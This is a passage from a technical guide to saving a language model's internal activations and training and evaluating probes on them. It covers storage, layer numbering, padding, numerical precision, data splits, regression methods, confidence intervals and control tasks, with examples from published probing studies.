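It is easy to miss a factor in this arithmetic. The KempnerForge guide considers about 2,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens, with a width of 4,096 and 4 bytes per number. Storing 32 layers would take about 4.4 TB, but the guide gives 256 GB. Its figure of about 1 GB for one layer and a batch of 16 sequences is correct, but 2,048 sequences make 128 such batches, each with 32 layers to store. Longer texts take a lot of space even one at a time. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, calculates 268 MB for four layers of a single 8,000-token sequence.

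Logits can take up more space than activations. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, storing all the logits at every position of the 10,000 prompts would take 512 GB at 2 bytes per logit, 31 times as much as one layer of activations. Storing only the 50 highest logits at each position, along with their 4-byte token IDs, would take 0.6 GB.

### What a single vector per prompt loses

Two common ways to reduce a prompt's activations to one vector are keeping the last token's activation and averaging over all tokens, called mean pooling. lmprobe uses the last token by default and reduces each prompt before saving it, which its documentation says cuts disk use by roughly 100 times. The reduction is permanent, so trying a different one means running the model again.

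Keeping only the last token's activations discards every variable that the model holds only at earlier positions. Darade and Thorat's probes read B^D perfectly at the position of D, which a file of output positions alone would have left out. Attention in a language model doesn't necessarily copy an earlier result to the last token, so a low probe score on last-token activations is weak evidence about whether the model computed the variable somewhere else.

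Mean pooling includes every position but loses their order. If two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5) whichever came first. Mean pooling also dilutes a signal that appears at only one position. Averaging over 200 tokens shrinks that signal to 1/200 of its size, but random variation shrinks only by a factor of √200, or about 14, if the tokens vary independently. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about 14 times lower than at the signal's own position.

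A probe that finds where something happens in a text needs a saved activation and a label for each token, so one vector per prompt is not enough. *Try training token-level probes* reports a small experiment of this kind, with about 100 samples and the language model Qwen2 0.5B, in which a probe marked the tokens that made a statement false. When disk space is short, a good compromise is to save activations at every position for a few hundred prompts and only at the positions named in the explanation for the rest.

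### Replaying a saved activation

Most extraction errors leave files that load normally and probes that train without complaint. One test catches several of them at once. In a standard transformer, everything after layer 16 depends on the prompt only through that layer's output at all positions. A researcher can therefore put a saved copy of this output back into the model and check that the logits match the saved ones:

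1. Choose a saved prompt whose record includes layer 16 at every position.
2. Run the model on a different prompt with the same number of tokens.
3. During this run, use a hook to replace layer 16's output with the saved tensor.
4. Compare the resulting logits with those saved for the first prompt.

The second prompt has to be different because the original prompt would give the right logits even if the replacement never happened. The match won't be exact, since rounding on a graphics processor can vary with batch size. The difference between two ordinary runs of the same prompt at different batch sizes gives a reasonable tolerance.

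The replay detects a tensor from the wrong layer, an unexpected normalisation, a serious loss of precision or changed weights. It can't detect wrong labels, and it can't detect a badly formatted prompt because the saved logits came from the same prompt.

### Layer numbers, hook points and normalisation

Different tools number layers differently. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the documentation for the Transformers library, the list of hidden states (its name for residual-stream activations) starts with the embeddings and then has one entry per layer, so a 32-layer model has 33 entries. The embeddings are entry 0, so entry 16 is the output of the sixteenth layer. A hook captures that output at `layers[15]`, because module numbers also start at zero. Someone who uses entry 16 for the training data and a hook on `layers[16]` for the test data would train the probe on the sixteenth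 layer's output and test it on the seventeenth's.

Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, so numbering the layers off by one may lower a probe's accuracy only slightly and go unnoticed. It can still reverse a conclusion about which layer computes a variable, because it confuses a layer's input with its output. The lmprobe package page, for example, describes layer 0 as the input embeddings, but its layer-by-layer comparison on a 32-layer model runs from 0 to 31. If layer 0 is the embeddings, that range omits the last layer's output. A researcher can check any tool's numbering by hooking every layer for one prompt and finding which copied tensor equals each saved one.

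Hook names can be ambiguous too. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the attention block's output and once as the residual stream after attention. Adding the MLP output to the saved tensor can show which one a file holds. In a model whose blocks add their outputs directly to the residual stream, the sum equals the layer's output minus its input if the tensor is the attention output, and the layer's full output if the tensor is the residual stream.

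Normalisation is another source of mismatches, especially at the last layer. Hugging Face warns that the final entry in its list may differ from the tensor it returns as the last hidden state, because some models normalise or otherwise process one of them. vLLM returns the last layer's output without normalisation. Many current models use RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

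y = g · h / √(mean of h²)

With all gains equal to 1, the final normalisation turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.85, 1.13), so it removes any information in the vector's length. To find out whether a file contains vectors from before or after this step, a researcher can multiply a saved vector by the model's output matrix. If this gives the saved logits, the vector was already normalised. If the researcher has to apply the final normalisation first to get those logits, the file contains the vector from before normalisation.

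A software upgrade can change a model's activations without changing its predictions. By default, version 2 of TransformerLens altered the weights as it loaded them, merging the normalisation gains into later matrices and centring what each block writes to the residual stream. Version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing. For a model with standard layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean anyway, both versions give the same next-token probabilities but different residual-stream vectors. If a probe with weights w was trained on the original vectors, its score on a centred vector would differ by the original vector's mean times the sum of w. Replaying the activations within either version won't reveal the difference, but a reader can detect it by averaging the entries of each vector, since the average is zero up to rounding in a centred file.

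### Padding, special tokens and chat templates

Software that runs prompts in batches adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The KempnerForge guide suggests keeping the final token by taking the last position, which is correct when all sequences have the same length or the padding is on the left. If the padding is on the right, this method saves the activation of a padding token for each shorter prompt. The mistake is hard to notice because a padding position can still attend to the real tokens before it, so its activation carries some information about the prompt and a probe may score well above chance on it. Running a few prompts one at a time, without padding, and comparing their activations with the saved ones reveals the problem.

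Tokenizers also add special tokens, such as one that marks the start of a text. If the prompt template already includes this token, the tokenizer may add a second one, which shifts every later position by one. The simplest test is to decode the saved token IDs of several prompts, special tokens included, and read the text with the chosen position marked.

Chat models need a template that wraps each message in markers showing who wrote it. A new model revision can change the template, and an option in the code can add or leave out the opening of the assistant's turn, which changes the last token. Some templates insert the current date, so the same script produces different tokens on different days. A stored hash of the template detects an edited template but not a new date. Rebuilding the token IDs from the stored prompt and comparing them with the saved IDs detects both.

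### Numerical precision

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 2-byte format that covers a wide range of values with few significant digits. Between 256 and 512, for example, it can represent only even numbers, so 300.7 becomes 300. NumPy has no bfloat16 type, and KempnerForge's function for saving `.npz` files raises an error on bfloat16 tensors. Converting to 4-byte floats first preserves every value but doubles the file size. PyTorch's `.pt` format can keep the original type.

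Converting to float16, the other common 2-byte format, is riskier. It has more significant digits, but values above 65,504 become infinite. lmprobe offers float16 to shrink its cache. This is fine for most activations, but some language models have a few entries far larger than the rest. A researcher can find the worst cases by counting infinite and undefined values. To catch subtler losses, they can also save a few hundred examples in 4-byte floats and check that the probe gives the same predictions on both copies.

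The program that runs the model can also affect the recorded activations. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between hidden states from Transformers and those from vLLM can cause bugs. Training a probe on hidden states from one program and testing it on those from the other is safe only after comparing the two sets on the same token IDs.

### Rows separated from their labels

When lmprobe publishes a dataset, it shuffles the prompts by default before dividing them among files, so that each file holds a representative mix. It can store the labels in the dataset's index and return them with the activations. If a researcher keeps the labels in a separate list in the original order, they may pair activations with the wrong labels.

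If every row gets a random label and the two labels are equally common, a probe will score about 50%, as if the model had no information about the variable. A partial mix-up is harder to recognise. If 20% of the rows have labels taken from other rows at random, even a probe that reads the variable perfectly will score about 90%, since about half of those labels are right by chance.

Two checks test whether the stored labels and activations match their prompts. The first runs the stored prompts through the program that defines the variable and compares its output with the stored labels. The second reruns the model on the saved token IDs of 20 randomly chosen rows and compares the new activations with the saved ones.

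Servers that handle many requests at once combine tokens from several prompts in a single forward pass, so activations from different requests can get mixed up before they are saved to a file. *vLLM-Lens* describes an interpretability plugin for vLLM that reads the boundaries between requests and assigns each slice of the activation tensor to the right request. Comparing the activations saved when the same prompts run alone and in a busy batch will show whether this works.

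### Tokens the model did not run again

A language model generates its response one token at a time. To save work, it caches the keys and values (the transformed vectors that attention reads) of all earlier tokens and runs only the newest token through its layers. When the cache is in use, the last hidden state that Transformers returns covers only the newest position, so a hook that overwrites its saved copy at each step ends up with activations for a single token of the response.

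Counting the rows is a good way to check a recording of activations. A prompt of 200 tokens and a response of 50 should give 249 rows per layer, one for each token the model processes, because it never processes the last token it generates. There can be fewer rows if the server reuses its cache across requests whose prompts start with the same text. If the first 120 tokens are already in the cache, an ordinary hook records only 129 rows, and the first row belongs to the 121st token. Someone who assumes it belongs to the first token will mislabel every row. There can also be extra rows, because vLLM often runs slightly past the end of a response. The vLLM-Lens plugin has to trim them.

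vLLM's own extraction feature avoids the problem with shared beginnings. As Schmitt-Ulms describes, it stores the hidden states in the same memory system as the cached keys and values, so a reused prefix keeps its activations. His post also lists chunked prefill, which processes a long prompt in pieces, among the functions this design enables. The current documentation, however, says that users must turn chunked prefill off. For any tool, the safest test is to run the full prompt and response again in one pass with no cache and compare the activations at every position.

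### Choosing the software

The main tools differ in which tensors they can reach and how much of the work they leave to the user.

| Tool | What it can record | What it does with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | residual stream at every layer; attention weights on request | returns tensors; the user writes the files |
| TransformerLens | any named hook point | returns a cache in memory |
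| nnsight | any module's input or output, locally or on a remote server | returns the values the user marks |
| vLLM | residual stream at chosen layers | writes one safetensors file per request |
| KempnerForge | outputs of named modules | writes an `.npz` file |
| lmprobe | residual stream, whole or pooled | caches or publishes it, and trains probes |
| probelab | chosen layers, components and tokens | builds a dataset and trains a probe per layer |

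TransformerLens or nnsight is usually better for a small model and a detailed explanation, because the explanation may involve individual attention heads or MLP outputs that vLLM's feature doesn't save. vLLM suits large models and long lists of prompts. By default it saves only the prompt's activations, but it now has an option to save those of the generated tokens too.

The vLLM-Lens plugin was 8.1 times faster than Transformers and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens in its developers' own benchmark, which used 1,000 completions from a model with 30 billion parameters. They ran the benchmark on the cluster they had tuned the plugin for, and they expect a new version of nnsight to roughly match the plugin's speed on a single machine.

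KempnerForge doesn't train probes, so that requires other software. lmprobe can train a probe from a list of labels and a matrix of activations saved by any tool. probelab handles every step from formatting prompts to comparing layers, and can also remove a probe's direction from the model to test whether the model's behaviour changes. According to its documentation, the layer with the most accurate probe isn't necessarily one where the direction affects behaviour.

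## Training and scoring a probe from saved activations

Training a linear probe on saved activations takes seconds, and the probe will fit almost anything. A residual-stream vector with 4,096 entries gives the probe 4,096 weights, so with 1,000 training examples it can usually match any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Its score means something only on examples that played no part in fitting or choosing it. In outline, with a layer, a penalty strength and a test score still to find:

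```
train, test = split_by_group(groups, test_share=0.2)

for layer in layers_to_compare:
    for penalty in [0.1, 1, 10, 100]:
        for fit, val in group_folds(train, folds=5):
            scaler = fit_scaler(X[layer][fit])
            probe = fit_probe(scaler(X[layer][fit]), y[fit], penalty)
            record(layer, penalty, score(probe, scaler(X[layer][val]), y[val]))

layer, penalty = best_average(records)
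scaler = fit_scaler(X[layer][train])
probe = fit_probe(scaler(X[layer][train]), y[train], penalty)
result = score(probe, scaler(X[layer][test]), y[test])      # run once
```

### Splitting by source

The rows of saved activations are not independent. One prompt of 200 tokens gives 200 rows per layer, and many prompts share a template or a number. Suppose each source item contributes four rows, and a researcher randomly puts 80% of the rows in the training set. About 99% of the test rows (1 − 0.2³) then have at least one other row from the same item in the training set, and the probe can score well by recognising the item. Keeping all rows from an item on the same side of the split prevents this.

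In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) corrected such an error in his earlier results. His probe, which ranks candidate answers to a question, scored 0.669 on a split where 195 item IDs appeared on both sides and 0.627 on a split without this overlap.

A leak can also hide a pattern while barely changing the average score. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained regression probes on long sequences in which neighbouring positions have similar labels. The median R² was 0.986 with a random split of positions, 0.970 when the test positions came from a separate stretch of the sequence, and 0.976 when they came from a different sequence. For one of the processes that generated the sequences, a steady fall in R² as a parameter increased was visible only with the two stricter splits.

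The choice of held-out data depends on the explanation being tested. Testing whether a model finds the quotient for any number and base requires new numbers and bases. If the explanation is also meant to hold for any wording of the question, the test set needs new templates. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors planted in problems, ran both kinds of test. In one, it held out whole base problems. In the other, it trained on four types of error and tested on the fifth.

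It helps to save a record of which groups are in which folds (the equal parts that take turns as held-out data). *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) used one fold file for all three of its models, so the held-out tasks were the same for each model. The same file can be used for every layer and every variable in an explanation.

### Scaling

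Entries of an activation can differ in size by a factor of hundreds. Most training methods penalise large weights, and an entry with small values needs a large weight to have any effect, so the penalty falls unevenly. Standardising fixes this by giving each entry j a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

h′ⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

The mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ must come from the training rows alone. Cross-validation trains the probe several times, leaving out a different fold each time, so both must be recomputed each time from the remaining rows. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) follows this rule and replaces a standard deviation of zero with 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an entry is constant.

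Including the test rows in the means usually changes little if they come from the same source as the training rows. It matters more when the test set is deliberately different. Standardising new prompts by their own mean would remove the shift the probe is meant to be tested on.

The weights of a probe trained on standardised activations are in standardised units, so a researcher has to divide each weight by sⱼ before comparing the probe's direction with another probe's or adding it to the residual stream in an intervention.

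### Logistic regression

For a variable with two values, the usual probe is logistic regression. It turns an activation into a probability,

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is 1 or 0. The sum, called binary cross-entropy, is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term is the L2 penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Without it, the weights grow forever if a plane can separate the training examples perfectly, because larger weights always push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. A probe for a variable with many values, such as a² modulo 113, needs one weight vector per value and a softmax in place of σ.

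Some software expresses the penalty as a strength, λ, and some as an inverse strength, C, so raising C weakens the penalty. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives λ = 10, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) gives C = 1.

When one class is rare, a probe trained with an unweighted loss can do well by nearly always predicting the other. Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the loss to give both classes equal total weight, so with 5 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email counted 350 times as much as an ordinary one. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With 1 to 10 spam emails, training on all the ordinary emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails raised the AUROC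 of their five best probes by 0.045 on average, but it made no difference with 50 to 150.

### Difference of means

A simpler probe needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation for each value of the variable and uses the line between them:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, b = −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2

The constant b puts the boundary halfway between the two means. This probe has no penalty to tune and is quick enough to run at every layer. It also suits matched pairs of prompts, because the subtraction cancels what the two prompts in each pair share.

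Its weakness is that it ignores how much each entry varies within a class. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, correct for this by multiplying by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

This is linear discriminant analysis, which Fisher introduced in 1936. Marks and Tegmark also prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if it has unlimited data and both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

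An example with two-entry activations shows how much the correction can matter. The class means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), with equally many examples in each class. Within each class, the entries vary independently, with variance 1 for the first and 16 for the second. The difference of means is (2, 4), so the noisier second entry gets twice the weight of the first. The correction divides each difference by that entry's variance, giving (2, 0.25).

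We find a direction's accuracy by projecting the activations onto it. Along (2, 4), the positive class has a mean of 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 and a standard deviation of √(4 × 1 + 16 × 16) = 16.1. The mean is 0.62 standard deviations above the boundary, so if the projections are normally distributed, 73% of the positive class falls on the correct side. Along (2, 0.25), the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the mean is 1.12 standard deviations above the boundary and 87% of the class falls on the correct side.

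| Probe | Direction | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second entry only | (0, 1) | 69% | 0.76 |
| Difference of means | (2, 4) | 73% | 0.81 |
| First entry only | (1, 0) | 84% | 0.92 |
| Difference of means on standardised entries | (2, 0.4) | 86% | 0.94 |
| Covariance-corrected | (2, 0.25) | 87% | 0.94 |

The plain difference of means does worse than a probe that ignores the second entry. Standardising closes most of the gap here because the entries vary independently, but it can't correct for entries that vary together, as many do in a real residual stream.

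The angle between (2, 4) and (2, 0.25) is about 56° (a cosine of about 0.55). So two reasonable probes trained on the same data for the same label can have quite different directions. A researcher who finds that a probe's direction differs from the one in an explanation should check what kind of probe was used before rejecting the explanation.

Marks and Tegmark argue that the difference of means, though less accurate, may be the better guess at how the model stores a variable. If another feature's direction overlaps with the variable's, logistic regression tilts away from the variable's direction to reduce the interference. The tilted direction separates the classes well in that dataset, but it may not be the direction along which the model stores the variable. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the corrected probe on data like the training set and the plain difference of means on other datasets.

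Estimation error can also produce a low cosine. Kirin's looped model runs the same layers four times for each token, and at layer 8 the cosine between the probes for the first and last loops was 0.27. Yet the last loop's probe ranked answers from first-loop activations nearly as well as the first loop's own probe. Kirin attributes this to the first loop holding the information weakly, so that a probe trained on it estimates the direction poorly.

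The covariance matrix is hard to estimate in high dimensions. For activation vectors with 4,096 entries, it has about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and with fewer examples than vector entries, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Adding a constant to its diagonal makes it invertible and works much like the penalty in logistic regression.

### Ridge regression

Some intermediate variables are quantities, such as the quotient N / B^D in the digit task. Ridge regression predicts these directly by minimising

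Σ (zᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

With centred activations as the rows of a matrix H and centred labels z, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀz

where I is the identity matrix. For a single standardised entry and 100 examples, λ = 10 shrinks the weight by a factor of 100/110, or about 9%. The shrinkage is stronger along directions in which the activations vary little, where an ordinary regression would mostly fit noise.

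Squared error gives the largest values the most influence. If quotients run from 0 to 10,000, the probe will fit the large ones and may miss the difference between 3 and 15. Predicting the logarithm spreads the influence more evenly, but it tests whether the model represents the logarithm linearly, which is a different claim. Researchers should choose the target based on the explanation they are testing, before they look at the scores.

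### Probes with a hidden layer

A probe with one hidden layer can read variables that no linear probe can:

ẑ = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The toy network takes two input bits, a and b. A probe that reads only two hidden units, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), can predict perfectly whether the bits differ.

Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, from an interpretability course, recommends starting with a linear probe and adding a hidden layer if the linear probe fails on information that seems to be present. It also recommends early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a validation set stops rising. A probe with 256 hidden units has about a million parameters when its input is a 4,096-entry activation vector, so it may score well by learning the task itself. Control tasks measure this effect.

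A probe with more capacity doesn't always score higher. Li, Ma and Wang trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether it had answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. They used 1,750 records with 3,584 entries each. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.829, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.783. A low score from a nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent from the activations, especially when examples are scarce.

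### Attention probes

All of these probes take one vector. If the variable could be at any of several positions, the researcher has to combine positions. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compare several ways to do so, such as averaging the scores of all tokens, taking the highest one or using only the last token. An attention probe learns how to weight the tokens. It has one vector q that determines where to look and another, v, that reads the variable:

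αₛ = softmax over s of (hₛ·q), score = Σ αₛ (hₛ·v)

If q is zero, every token gets the same weight, and the probe averages the scores. The research group EleutherAI starts training from q = 0 in its version of the probe. That version can have several token weightings, called heads, and also learns whether to give more weight to earlier or later positions.

The best probing method depends on where the texts differ. Bajwa and Poesio probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for sycophancy, using replies that shared a template and differed mainly in the last content word. Last-token probes performed best, and the attention probe came close because it could learn to give that word more weight. For high-stakes situations, where the evidence is spread over the whole conversation, a logistic-regression probe that averaged over tokens reached an AUROC of 0.774 on new data, compared with 0.755 for the attention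 probe and about 0.69 for the last-token probes.

EleutherAI likewise found that averaging probes beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets and lost to them on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging probes on the first collection, but were not clearly better than last-token probes on the second. The averaging probes also did better when trained with LBFGS than with AdamW, so a difference in score between two types of probe can partly come from the choice of optimiser.

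The simplest way to test an explanation that involves a specific position is to train a probe on activations from that position. An attention probe can find the quotient elsewhere in the prompt, so its success doesn't support the claim that the model holds the quotient at D.

### Choosing the layer and the penalty

When a researcher tests many probes and picks the best score, that score is partly due to luck. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains any information about a variable, and a researcher tests a probe from each layer on the same 200 examples, half of them positive. Each probe's accuracy has an expected value of 50% and a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. If the 32 accuracies are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be on average 2.07 standard deviations above 50%, or about 57%.

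Real layers are less independent than this, because each one inherits most of its residual stream from the layer before, so the gain from luck is usually smaller. Researchers can avoid it entirely by choosing the layer on data they don't use for the final score. Bajwa and Poesio chose theirs by cross-validation on the training set, with both members of each matched pair in the same fold. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers. It used one selection set to pick the best layer for each dataset, then tested those six probes further, so choosing the best layers inflated only the scores on the selection set.

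Many studies set aside a fixed share of the data for choosing settings such as the penalty and the layer. Bau Lab suggests using 80% of the data for training and 10% each for validation and testing. With little data, nested cross-validation uses the examples more efficiently. An outer loop holds out each fifth of the groups in turn for testing, and an inner loop divides the rest again to choose the penalty. Li, Ma and Wang used five outer folds, three inner folds and four values of the penalty setting C. A single probe then requires 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 fits to choose the penalty and five more for the final scores. The three researchers also fixed the layer in advance at 70% of the model's depth instead of tuning it.

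With only a few positive examples, even this may use up too many of them. Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set in their main experiments and kept the same default settings throughout, to simulate a case where every positive example is needed for training.

When an explanation names the layers, the researcher reports the score at each one, including those where the explanation predicts a low score. Searching for the best layer is useful for exploration, but the top-scoring layer may be arbitrary. In Bajwa and Poesio's sweep for deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996. They used layer 12, the earliest with the top score, but differences that small are not evidence of where the model computes the variable.

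### What the scores measure

Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't require a threshold. If two positive examples score 3 and 1 and two negative examples score 2 and 0, the positive example scores higher in three of the four positive–negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Adding 100 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it puts every example above a threshold of zero, so accuracy at that threshold falls to 50%. Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC as their main measure because no single threshold suited all their probes and datasets.

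Checking whether a probe agrees with an explanation requires turning the probe's scores into predictions, so the researcher has to set a threshold using training or validation data. When testing the explanation on new prompts, the researcher should keep the scaler, weights and threshold fixed, because refitting them tests a weaker claim.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common positive examples are, so it can make a probe look more useful than it is when they are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore also report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is the share of positive examples a probe finds when it wrongly flags 1% of the negative ones. If one example in 1,000 is positive, then even when a probe finds half of the positives at that rate, only about 5% of the examples it flags are positive.

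On held-out data, R² is negative if the probe does worse than always predicting the mean. Even a probe with a high R² can make large errors. Darade and Thorat's best probes for the quotient had an R² of 0.96, so their typical error was √0.04, or 20%, of the quotient's standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 100, the probe would often be off by about 20. It would track the quotient's approximate size but not identify its exact value, and the explanation may claim more than that.

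A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that when it gives examples a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are positive. Li, Ma and Wang point out that AUROC can't measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the two-dimensional example, σ(2h₁ + 0.25h₂) is the exact probability of the positive class. Applying σ to the difference-of-means score instead gives an overconfident probe. It assigns its answer a probability of more than 95% on about 88% of inputs, but is right on only 76% of those.

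For this probe, dividing the score by 13 before applying σ restores calibration. With real data, a researcher can estimate the correction by fitting a logistic regression to the probe's scores on validation data. Recalibrating doesn't make the probe more accurate, because the order of the scores stays the same. Class weights also distort probabilities. After the 350-fold weighting in the spam example, an output of 50% corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% in the original mix of emails.

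### Confidence intervals

For n independent test examples, the standard error of an accuracy A is √(A(1 − A)/n). An accuracy of 85% on 200 examples has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 90%. If the 200 rows are 10 tokens from each of 20 prompts, they contain less information than this formula assumes. With m rows per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the probe's errors on the same prompt, the effective number of examples is

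n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.5, the 200 rows are worth about 36 independent examples, and the interval widens to roughly 73% to 97%.

Resampling whole groups avoids having to estimate ρ. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for probes that detect malicious instructions in what a computer-using agent sees. Its test set has 20 runs of the agent, each with several steps:

1. Draw 20 runs from the test set at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
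2. Collect every step of the drawn runs.
3. Compute the AUROC of the same trained probe on these steps.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

This cluster bootstrap measures only how much the score depends on the choice of test runs. Repeating the whole procedure with new splits can also show how much the score varies when the probe is trained on different data. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated their training with ten random seeds for two of their models and five for the others. The bootstrap also fails when a probe makes no errors, because every resample then scores 100% and the interval has no width. Twenty test runs without an error are still compatible with errors in up to about 14% of all runs.

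To confirm a prediction that a variable is absent, the confidence interval for the probe's accuracy must be narrow as well as include chance. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tests whether probes can recover patients' race from vectors that a language model produces when summarising text. It resamples patients, because one patient may contribute several examples, and calls an accuracy consistent with guessing if the interval contains 20%, the chance level for five equally common classes. Such an interval can be narrow with 2,500 examples, but with a small test set it might run from 15% to 40%, so the probe could still be recovering the variable at well above chance.

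A comparison between a probe on a block's output and one on its input should include an interval for the difference in accuracy. Suppose the probes score 88% and 84% on the same 500 prompts, with 30 prompts that only the output probe gets right and 10 that only the input probe gets right. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives an interval from −0.3 to 8.3 points. Using the pairing gives 1.5 to 6.5 points, because prompts that both probes get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. When there are several rows per prompt, the bootstrap keeps this pairing if both probes use the same resampled prompts each time.

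Small test sets can make such differences look larger than they are. Kirin measured how much adding activations to simple features, such as answer length, improved predictions of whether a model's answer would be correct. On 170 questions, the AUROC rose by 0.141, but the held-out set had only about 19 incorrect answers, and the interval ran from 0.004 to 0.290. On 510 new questions, the gain was 0.095, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.157.

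## Separating what the model encodes from what the probe learns

A probe can score well on clean held-out data, with a narrow confidence interval, even when much of its score comes from its own training. If the activations identify the input, the probe may learn to look up or compute the variable itself, even though the model never did. The usual check is to compare its score with that of a probe trained on random labels or on the activations of an untrained network.

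### How much a linear probe can memorise

A linear probe with a constant term can reproduce any labels on d + 1 activations of d entries each, provided the activations are in general position (in a plane, for example, no three points may lie on one line). To see why, append a 1 to every activation. General position makes the d + 1 extended vectors linearly independent, so the equations

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, d + 1

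have exactly one solution for w and b, whatever the targets yᵢ. Setting each target to +1 or −1 gives any two-way labelling. In a plane, a line can split the corners of a triangle in every possible way. It can't do this for four points, which is why no linear probe could read d from the toy network's first layer.

For activations with 4,096 entries, the guarantee covers 4,097 examples, but a probe can often memorise labels for more. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a random two-way labelling of 8,194 examples still has a 50% chance of being linearly separable.

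Testing on held-out data exposes a probe that has only memorised its training examples. But if the activation at each position identifies the word there, the probe can memorise a label for each word and apply those labels to new sentences. Splitting the data by sentence doesn't prevent this, because the same words occur on both sides of the split.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability by giving probes a task that they could solve only by memorising words. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a singular noun, an adjective and so on, with 45 possible tags. The control task works as follows:

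1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw a tag at random, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same type of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Score it on held-out sentences and compare the result with the real task:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

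A control task might label the word "the" as a verb everywhere it occurs. A model wouldn't learn that rule from ordinary text, so the probe has to learn it from the control labels. The probe can only guess the labels of words that don't occur in its training set, which limits control accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. For the last two rows below, they limited the probe to ten combinations of the activation's entries or to ten hidden units.

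| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Shrinking it to ten units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Using fewer training sentences or a suitable penalty on large weights also raised selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise it.

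Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have looked up words. The probe's errors give some further evidence of what it did. The probe with a hidden layer often tagged singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had enough capacity to detect a plural ending and a proper noun separately and then combine them. If so, its answer came partly from what the probe learned, not just from what the model encodes.

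Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may make words easier to identify without representing parts of speech any better.

The same method works for an intermediate variable if the random labels are assigned to something that recurs in the test set. In the network that Lepori and colleagues trained on a² + b modulo 113, linear probes recover b² perfectly although the task doesn't need it. A researcher could give each value of b a random label in place of its square. If the activation contains a plain copy of b, a linear probe should learn these labels as easily as the squares, so selectivity would be close to zero. If a network instead keeps only b², 2 and 111 produce the same activation.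 No probe could then give them different labels, and control accuracy would stay near 50%.

A control task adds nothing when the training and test sets share no items. If the test prompts in the digit task contain only new numbers, a probe can't learn those numbers' random labels from training, so every probe will score at chance on the control task.

### What selectivity depends on

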